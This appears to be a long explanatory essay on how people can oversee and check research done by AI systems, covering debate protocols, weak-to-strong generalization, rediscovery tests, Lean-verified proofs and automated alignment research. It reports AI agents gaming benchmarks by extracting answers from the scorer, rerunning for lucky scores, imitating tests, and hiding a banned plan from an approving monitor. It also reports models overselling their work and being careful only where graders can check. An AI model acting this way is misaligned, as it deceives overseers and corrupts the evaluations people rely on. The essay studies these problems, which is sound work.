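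Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. The judge can't solve it by siding with a debater who insists there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. An assistant can produce a flawed argument without being able to locate the flaw, by generating long arguments until one reaches the conclusion it is arguing for.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate to deal with this problem. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true and does not have to say which part is wrong. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until they reach something a person can judge.

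In the example, the estimator could give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 1,024 steps are right is only 36%. The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without locating the error, and if the prover can't locate it either, it can't show that any of the estimates is far off.

However, a sound argument with 1,024 necessary steps would also get 36%. To win, an honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates are slightly wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call this property stability. A long proof that depends on every step doesn't have it, but five independent tests of the lining might, because the conclusion could still hold if any one of them were in doubt.

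Under this assumption, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The guarantee also requires the human judge to be right about the smallest parts, and both systems to have learned to debate well. It is a mathematical result, so it doesn't show that trained models would behave this way. It is also unclear how much research can be put into stable form. Scientists commonly measure a quantity in several ways, but conceptual arguments in alignment research often depend on a single chain of reasoning.

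### A growing gap in ability

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games: debate, a wargame, the party game Mafia, and one about hidden backdoors in computer code. They compared the players using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings. A player who is g points behind wins with probability

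1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

so someone 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

The rules of a game can favour the overseer, as when a critic helps a judge. If this advantage is worth 400 points, an overseer 400 points weaker than the system would succeed half the time. It might do better to oversee a model 200 points stronger than itself, which then oversees the system. Each stage would succeed 76% of the time, and both would succeed 58% of the time. With four stages of 100 points each, the chance falls to 52%, because more stages can fail. If the total gap is 800 points, even the best number of stages gives only a 33% chance.

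Those numbers are invented, but Engels and colleagues found the same pattern. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap, and that the rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. In the debates, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters made no difference to the judges' success. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder. The stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

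Developers could try to reduce the gap by training oversight assistants, AI systems built only to help people check other systems' work. The experiments give some reason to expect this to help. GPT-4 gave people poor advice about what to investigate, but nobody had trained it for that task. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the outcome depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, so an oversight assistant might not have to match the system it checks in every respect. Its developers could reward it when the evaluator reaches the correct verdict, not merely when she finds its critique convincing.

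This reward needs questions with known answers, and the training may be slow. When Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to convince their judge, the critic improved, but slowly, perhaps because the judge gave noisy verdicts and rarely changed them.

A developer would also have to test the assistant together with the people who will use it, since a good critic is of little help to someone who only repeats what it says. The water manager could run a small version of this test using old reports, some sound and some with errors that chemists have already found. She could judge half of them with the critic's help and half without it, then count the correct verdicts and the real errors she identified in each half.

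## Does good research behaviour carry over to questions nobody can check?

The graders in Clymer's procedure score short reports on fairly familiar questions. People would then rely on the assistant for long investigations that nobody could score in training, on unfamiliar questions such as how a pipe lining behaves over twenty years. His fourth premise is that good behaviour on the short reports carries over to the long investigations. Critics and debate can help graders score more than they could alone, but so far not investigations like these.

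Ability and honesty might not carry over together. A developer can confirm ability by setting the assistant a hard question whose answer she knows and the assistant doesn't. Barring luck or a leak, an assistant that finds the answer must have been able to find it. (A failure shows less, because the assistant may not have tried.)

Honesty is harder to confirm, because an assistant that is honest only where someone can check will pass every test the developer can grade, as the human simulator does. Some evidence also suggests that honesty carries over less well than ability. Greenblatt found that models oversold their work most often on tasks at the limit of what they could do.

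### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by putting a small model in the evaluator's place. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is

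performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The large model has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so it has recovered 0.6 of the gap. If it had copied the small model's answers exactly, it would have recovered none of the gap.

A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a great deal from pretraining, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This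 task is the middle step of RLHF, so it is the closest of the three to training a research assistant on ratings.

The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

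Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a student trained this way did worse than its supervisor on one set of yes-or-no questions, recovering −10.76% of the gap. Rewarding confidence also strengthens whatever the student already believes, including its false beliefs.

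Two features of the experiment probably make the problem look easier than it is, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. A future model will have learned a lot about how people think, so it may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 was also trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for research beyond human ability.

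Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, identifies the main limits as the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and training the student too long on the supervisor's labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes teaching the student when to trust a weak label. It also reports, from a review of earlier work, that label errors do far more damage when the new questions differ from the training questions, as they would for a research assistant.

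Calculating the ceiling requires correct labels, so a developer can compute the gap recovered only on tasks where somebody knows the answers.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Clymer's graders might do better than a weak supervisor if they stick to questions they can grade well. Their labels would then be mostly right, but the questions would be too easy. Earlier evidence on whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones is mixed, according to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Peter Hase and others found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Zhiqing Sun and others found that models trained to answer easy questions did not reliably answer harder ones, but that reward models trained on easy tasks could judge harder ones.

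In a finer test, Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question in six sets from the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. They sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew. At large gaps, some models did worse than they had without this training.

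The difficulty estimates were also only weakly related to what people find hard. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. A developer therefore can't assume that questions that seem easy to her are easy for the assistant, or that she knows how large a jump in difficulty she is asking it to make.

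These results are discouraging, but they come from a setting that differs from research questions nobody can check. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from worked answers rather than from grades on their reasoning. Difficulty here also refers to how hard a question is to answer, and a question that is easy to answer can still be impossible to grade.

Two other experiments suggest that carry-over depends on how similar the tasks look. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small planning problems helped with larger ones in the same format. When the same procedure appeared in a different format, the gains were close to zero or negative, although two-stage training improved them considerably. In *MetaLint* (2025), researchers trained a model to find violations of simple coding rules and tested it on harder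 rules. The skill carried over when every prompt stated the rule. When they used the same 50,000 examples with a general instruction to find problems, which is closer to "do good research", the model scored zero on the hard rules under a strict marking scheme.

All of these experiments measure whether answers are correct, so they test ability. The closest evidence on the habits rewarded by process grading is the weak transfer between truth-seeking measures described earlier.

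### Training proxies

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which people want the assistant to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to grade. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An assistant that predicts these results well may have learned what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it may only have learned to predict the results of flawed tests.

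They list three conditions for the training to carry over:

1. Doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
2. That link still holds when the assistant moves from training to real use.
3. The assistant's performance also survives the move.

For the water manager, the true task is to judge leaching over twenty years, and a proxy might be to predict the results of twelve-month laboratory tests. The first condition fails if the lining becomes brittle only in its eighth year. The second fails if the link holds for the linings in the training data but not for a new polymer. The third fails if the assistant predicts well in training but badly on the utility's own data. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two, because developers can keep training an assistant on its work in real use.

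Testing the first condition is circular, because someone has to grade the true task to find out whether the proxy tracks it, and people use a proxy because they can't grade the true task. Bowkis and colleagues think this could be solved by a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a proxy will work, or by a better way of grading the true task. They don't think that success at fuzzy tasks such as writing shows that training on checkable tasks generalises to everything else, because people can judge writing and developers probably trained on those judgements.

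A developer may still be able to check a proxy against the true task if grading that task is slow or expensive but possible. Training may take tens of thousands of grades, while checking the proxy might take a hundred, which the developer could get by paying for careful expert reviews or waiting for long experiments to finish. This doesn't help if nobody can grade the true task at all.

An agent can also score well on a proxy but do poorly at what the proxy is meant to measure. *EurekaBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find the mechanism behind a set of observations. The strongest agents were about as good as human scientists at predicting the data, but much worse at drawing scientific insights from what they had found. A developer who saw only the prediction scores would have missed this gap.

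### Rediscovery

Clymer and Redwood Research both suggested withholding recent findings from an assistant and seeing whether it rediscovers them. Researchers have now tried this several times.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the research question and data from each of 30 published studies of language models, and had them design and run the experiments themselves. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 48% of the published findings on average, and 52% of its own claims matched them. About two-thirds of its other claims contradicted the published study, and only 11% were plausible alternatives. Most errors came from planning the research and drawing conclusions, not from writing code. For example, one study tested for racial bias in medical predictions by removing every sign of race from patients' notes and then adding back a single label.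 The agents all added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race.

Wang and colleagues ran these tests mainly in August 2025, so the scores are out of date. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used newer models in Station, a system where six agents choose their own directions and read each other's papers. They took three papers from a leading machine-learning conference, divided each paper's findings into about ten parts and cut off web access. The table shows the share of findings that Station and two other research systems recovered, given similar time for experiments.

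| Subject of the paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning in a game-playing agent | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language models' outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

Station did worst on the task that left the agents most freedom. Du and Chung also report that the agents tended to pursue easier questions and justify them as important. To counter this, Du and Chung added a supervising agent that held the others to their plans, and regular pauses for self-assessment. Without these additions, recovery on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Even with them, the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers found uninteresting or unpromising. People would be relying on this kind of judgement where nobody can check the results.

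An assistant may also remember a finding instead of rediscovering it. Station scored highest on the oldest of the three papers, from 2025, which could have been in its models' training data. Memory can't fully explain this score, since the other systems used the same or similar models and recovered far less. Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage on papers published before their models' training data ended, though they had only a few papers in each group.

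*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a clearer example of remembering. A 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two accounts was the real reinterpretation of a theory, in cases such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's aether. It was right 87% of the time when the researchers named the cases and 48% when they disguised them, where guessing would score 50%. But there were only five cases, two of them invented, and the model still got the relativity case right every time it was disguised.

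The surest way to rule out memory is to train a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model of this kind with a cut-off of 1930. Robin Sloan asked it whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, a connection Claude Shannon worked out in 1937, and its answer was no. Sloan says this wasn't a fair test, because nobody has yet trained talkie to reason at length. He also mentions a much harder test favoured by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: give a model everything up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity.

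Old text is scarce, so a model trained on it will probably be weaker than the assistant people want to use, and its successes and failures may not carry over to that assistant. Researchers can also give away part of the answer through their choice of question, because they know which puzzles of 1911 turned out to matter. An assistant working on an open problem would not have that help.

Ability in one field may not extend to another, either. Gabriel Manso of MIT tested GPT-5.5 on questions from 260 recent papers in seven fields, according to a summary on OpenAI's forum. The model did better in quantum physics than in general relativity, so a developer who had tested it on only one would have misjudged it on the other.

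Rediscovery tests say even less about honesty. Du and Chung counted only the findings that a report recovered, so a report could include any number of false findings without losing marks. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, explain why this matters. They argue mathematically that a model that proposes things beyond its training data will produce falsehoods along with discoveries. If a share γ of its plausible but unconfirmed proposals is true, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is

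γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.2, the model produces four false proposals for every discovery. The formula leaves out that an assistant can test its proposals before reporting them. Where no test exists, an honest assistant would label all five proposals as conjectures, but it would get the same score for rediscovery as an assistant that presented them as findings.

### Grading months later

Much research is hard to check now but will be easier to check later. A strategy paper that recommends a supplier contains predictions about prices and delays, which a manager can check six months later. Developers could store an assistant's advice, ask users what happened, and train on the results.

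AI forecasters already get delayed grades of this kind, and researchers can simulate the delay. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system that proposes research questions from literature frozen at a past date. Researchers then score the questions by what the field did over the following five years. This score is objective, but it rewards predicting what scientists will work on, which may differ from what they should work on. For example, a system in 1870 would have scored well by proposing more experiments on the aether, an idea physicists later abandoned.

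Delayed grades are also noisy. Suppose one assistant's advice turns out well 70% of the time and another's 60%. Each would need about 180 graded decisions before the difference is twice its standard error. A company might collect that many on small purchases, but not on pipe linings, and it will probably have replaced both assistants before the results are in. People also see only the results of the choice they made.

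### Keeping the experts in reserve

A developer can also choose tasks that experts can grade but the people doing the training cannot. For example, accountants could train an assistant by grading its process on chemistry questions, and chemists who took no part in the training could then grade its conclusions. It would be good evidence for Clymer's proposal if the training made the conclusions more accurate. If the reports looked more careful but were no more accurate, that would support Gillen's prediction that such training produces slop.

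Bowkis and colleagues recommend, as future work, experiments on tasks of this sort and on finished research from after a model's knowledge cut-off. Burns and colleagues ran a version of this design with models in both roles. The disputed study of whether training on approval makes models misleading used a similar design, with an answer key in place of the experts. Approval rose while correctness hardly changed, but the rewards stood in for approval of finished answers. None of the experiments described here had non-experts grade an assistant's research process and then had experts judge what the assistant had learned.

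A good result would show that behaviour carried over from questions accountants can grade to questions chemists can grade. The developer would still have to assume that it extends to questions nobody can grade. She could test jumps in expertise of several sizes, from laypeople to students and from students to professors, and see whether the benefit shrinks as it did for Kordi and colleagues.

### Whether the assistant can tell the difference

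All these tests use questions that someone can eventually grade, so they are open to Gillen's objection that an assistant may recognise such questions. If training penalises carelessness only where graders can see it, an assistant may learn to be careful only there, even without planning to deceive anyone.

In the same discussion, another participant argued that continued training could make even a scheming model perform well on average, though it might still behave very badly in a few concentrated cases. Gillen replied that an average means little if it leaves room for mistakes the model can get away with. For example, the manager's decision depends largely on one judgement she can't check, about whether six months of data can be extrapolated to twenty years. If the assistant is careless only about that, nearly all of the report could be excellent and she could still approve a lining that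 leaches.

Random audits deal with part of the problem. Suppose a developer picks 50 finished reports at random and pays experts to examine them thoroughly. If the assistant cut corners in 5% of its reports, and the experts always notice, they have a 92% chance of catching at least one. The assistant can't predict which reports the developer will pick, but it may be able to identify the kinds of claim no expert could assess, and an audit won't catch carelessness there.

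Gillen thought that hiding from a model which questions can be checked would require restricting its knowledge. A model like talkie is restricted in this way, since it can't know which open problems of 1930 were later solved. Delayed grading may achieve something similar without making the assistant weaker. When an assistant answers an open question today, neither it nor the developer knows whether someone will settle the question within two years. The developer has to save the original answer and grade that, because a newer model may have read the solution. The assistant could still guess that some questions, such as those about conceptual arguments, will probably never be graded.

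## What do experts find when they check research done by AI?

In 2026, experts checked several large pieces of research that AI systems had done mostly on their own. Mathematical proofs were the easiest to check because a computer can verify them, and the hardest were open-ended studies that few people were qualified to judge.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step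 of a mathematical argument.

A Lean proof consists of a formal statement of the theorem and a series of steps meant to prove it. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. An evaluator who knows no mathematics can have a computer run this check, so she needs almost no expertise for the narrow question of whether the formal statement is true. Good writing has no effect on the result.

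An evaluator needs expertise to tell whether the formal statement means what the author says it means. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is divisible by seven, because there are no such numbers. A theorem with twenty technical assumptions, two of which contradict each other, is just as empty, but the contradiction is much harder to notice.

A proof can also be correct but prove something other than what people wanted. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. It described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the weak kind of existence that the Lean code establishes doesn't meet the official problem description unless the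 proof also establishes further properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the announcement, but his objection would hold even if the code had no mistakes.

Lean can accept code even when the written proof that accompanies it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, an incorrect proof of a true theorem and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The theorem says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The incorrect proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the right value is 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that the code had passed might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

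Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that OpenAI had published in September. In one place, the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The paper's bound is therefore stronger than the one Lean verified. The researchers don't say that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who reuses the paper's bound would be relying on something nobody has verified.

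Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Their argument concerns the hardest possible cases, so it doesn't rule out reliable translation of ordinary papers. But the mismatches keep occurring. In December, OpenAI released six papers, totaling about 465 pages, that claim to disprove a famous conjecture about four-dimensional spaces. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* reports that the Lean proof covers only the central claim and reaches it by a different route from the papers.

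Lean also can't show whether a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. The announcement relied on Thomas Bloom's website, which listed the problems as open only because Bloom didn't know of a solution. Formal proofs of all ten results would not have exposed the mistake.

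Specialists are also needed to judge whether results are important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### Proofs that no computer has checked

More than half of the main results had no Lean proof when OpenAI released them. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. Reports differ on who found the errors. Fakti's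 *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) credits outside experts.

Experts had not had time to read most of the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals are not a measure of the error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An earlier test gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were likely correct. OpenAI had also been confident in a sixth, which turned out to be wrong. The October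 model is much newer, so its error rate could be far lower.

The error rate also depends on how many problems the model failed to solve. Suppose it solved about 335 of the 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest. About 37 of the 372 published results would then be wrong, or 10%. A false theorem can't pass Lean if the formal statement is right. So if all 37 results are false, they would be among the 215 or so without a Lean proof, and about 17% of those would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. Readers could then try to estimate how often it produces convincing but wrong proofs.

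The three withdrawn papers shared one mistake. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said he wasn't surprised that an error had spread between manuscripts. Two papers in the same family therefore shouldn't count as independent support for a claim.

Poor writing makes the errors harder to find, both for experts and for anyone relying on them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University had a similar reaction to some of the manuscripts, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

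A non-expert can at least find out which results have passed a formal check. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and nearby fields, puts a badge on each family of results that has a Lean proof. The non-expert can treat results without a badge as conjectures until specialists have read them.

### Research scored by a number

A test score can show whether a machine learning method works, even though experiments in the field often have no proof to check. Anthropic has used test scores to grade teams of AI agents that do alignment research.

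In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a problem Burns and colleagues had studied. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

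The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the correct one. In programming, they grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were usually right. They also ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels.

Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. An agent could submit its predictions, change one from A to B, and resubmit them. If the score rose, B was the correct label. The agents did this for the five test questions they were least certain about. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

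For the main experiment, the researchers therefore used a set of chatbot comparisons that was harder to exploit. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 97% still partly reflects repeated attempts on the same test. The researchers got a better check by applying two of the agents' methods to new data. The best one worked in both mathematics and programming, and the other worked only in mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance.

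Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. This supports the hope that checking research is easier than producing it, at least for experts in the field who have a reliable test to run. Wen and colleagues expect methods to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for the score.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each behaviour, four AI agents surveyed the literature, then five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out. Each of the five proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about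 half an hour and a separate program scored the model. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

As with the performance gap, the score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, here from the untrained model's score to a perfect one. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For example, scores of 80% and 20% have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method produced no improvement on one of the tests, its overall score was zero. The table gives the best score for each behaviour.

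| Behaviour | Share of possible improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
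| Sycophancy | 26% |

The agents made the least progress on sycophancy, concealed uncertainty and hallucination, which are among the faults that matter most to someone relying on a research report. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differed between behaviours.

The researchers also kept one test per behaviour hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on this test in all ten cases, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are much stronger evidence than the scores in the table because the agents could not adjust their methods to a test they never saw. When agents worked towards only one visible test, the improvement did not carry over.

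Training can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But the tests were small, so a score usually had to fall by 11 to 13 points before they rejected the method. The instruction-following score fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but ten out of ten would be surprising, even allowing for the fact that several of the runs started from the same model. A careful reader could notice this pattern in the published figures without knowing how any of the methods work.

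### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. Their ideas covered seven behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

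The people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, so they could not fix what went wrong. The agents' result was the best of about 150 methods for each behaviour. If all 150 were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would still be about eight points above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that an agent that can try hundreds of ideas for about $4 an hour will often find something better than a person's first attempt, but not that the agent has better judgement.

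An AI monitor later read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and another review confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had run the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it had made training data that imitated the tests, and in 8, it had tried to hide a banned plan from the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a winning method.

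Many of the agents described what they were doing in their written reasoning. One called its repeated runs "just a lottery". Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the 2.4% figure may be weak evidence about an agent that is.

### Research that its original authors judged

Many research questions can't be settled by a proof or a score. One way to test AI systems on such questions is to choose one that experts have already answered but whose answer they haven't yet published. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about personas and one about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote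 the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers. The table's last column is a judgement of how much someone outside the field could have noticed.

| | Personas | TabPFN | The authors' objections | Visible to a non-expert? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 | Unprincipled choice of data and experiments; conclusions that did not follow from the evidence | Partly |
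| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 | Dense writing; hard to tell what mattered | Yes, but she might blame herself |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 | Limited interest; not well justified over earlier work | Hardly |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 | New datasets and some new methods, but mostly based on earlier work | Hardly |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 | Clear rejection | |

The first row contains the most serious faults. The agents proposed directions much like the original authors' own, tested them on small hand-made or synthetic datasets, and rejected them. They presented these negative results as real findings, although the experiments were too weak to support them. The water manager could face the same fault. If one in five samples of the lining leaches, an assistant that tests three samples has a 51% chance of finding no leaching. She can see that it tested only three, and a colleague who knows some statistics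 could tell her that this is too few, but neither could easily tell whether the samples resembled pipes that had spent years in the ground.

The agents' records showed other faults. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unused. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. Evaluators can check a page limit or an unspent budget without expertise in the field. These faults are a good reason not to rely on the conclusions yet, though they don't prove the conclusions wrong.

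Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were bad enough that any bias made no difference. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared. They haven't yet tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

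AI-written papers have fared better in ordinary peer review. One of three manuscripts by AI Scientist-v2, a system that Du and Chung compared with Station, scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. A leading language-research conference also accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, prepared with some human help. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewers also have only a few hours for each paper, whereas the original authors had spent months on the question.

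### AI reviewers

Kirgis and colleagues had the agents send their drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing findings and continued in the same direction.

In this case, the criticism was available before any person had read the papers. The manager could likewise ask for every review of her report that the assistant received, along with what it changed in response. She could then see, without judging the chemistry, that five reviewers had objected to the choice of solvent and that the assistant had only added a sentence about limitations.

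The quality of the AI reviewers is less clear. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the right verdict every time. The overlap between the AI reviewers' objections and the authors' is better evidence, but a useful reviewer must also recognise good work, and this experiment included none. In an anecdote about the mathematics manuscripts, the mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Nobody can judge that answer until experts have settled whether the result is right.

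AI reviewers do better when they have something definite to compare. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether one part of the Navier–Stokes paper matched the Lean code. In under three and a half minutes, it found that the paper needed four derivatives and the code needed five. It also pointed to the relevant lines, so the researchers could confirm the difference themselves. But they had already named the passage that worried them, which made the search much easier.

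### Which errors needed an expert

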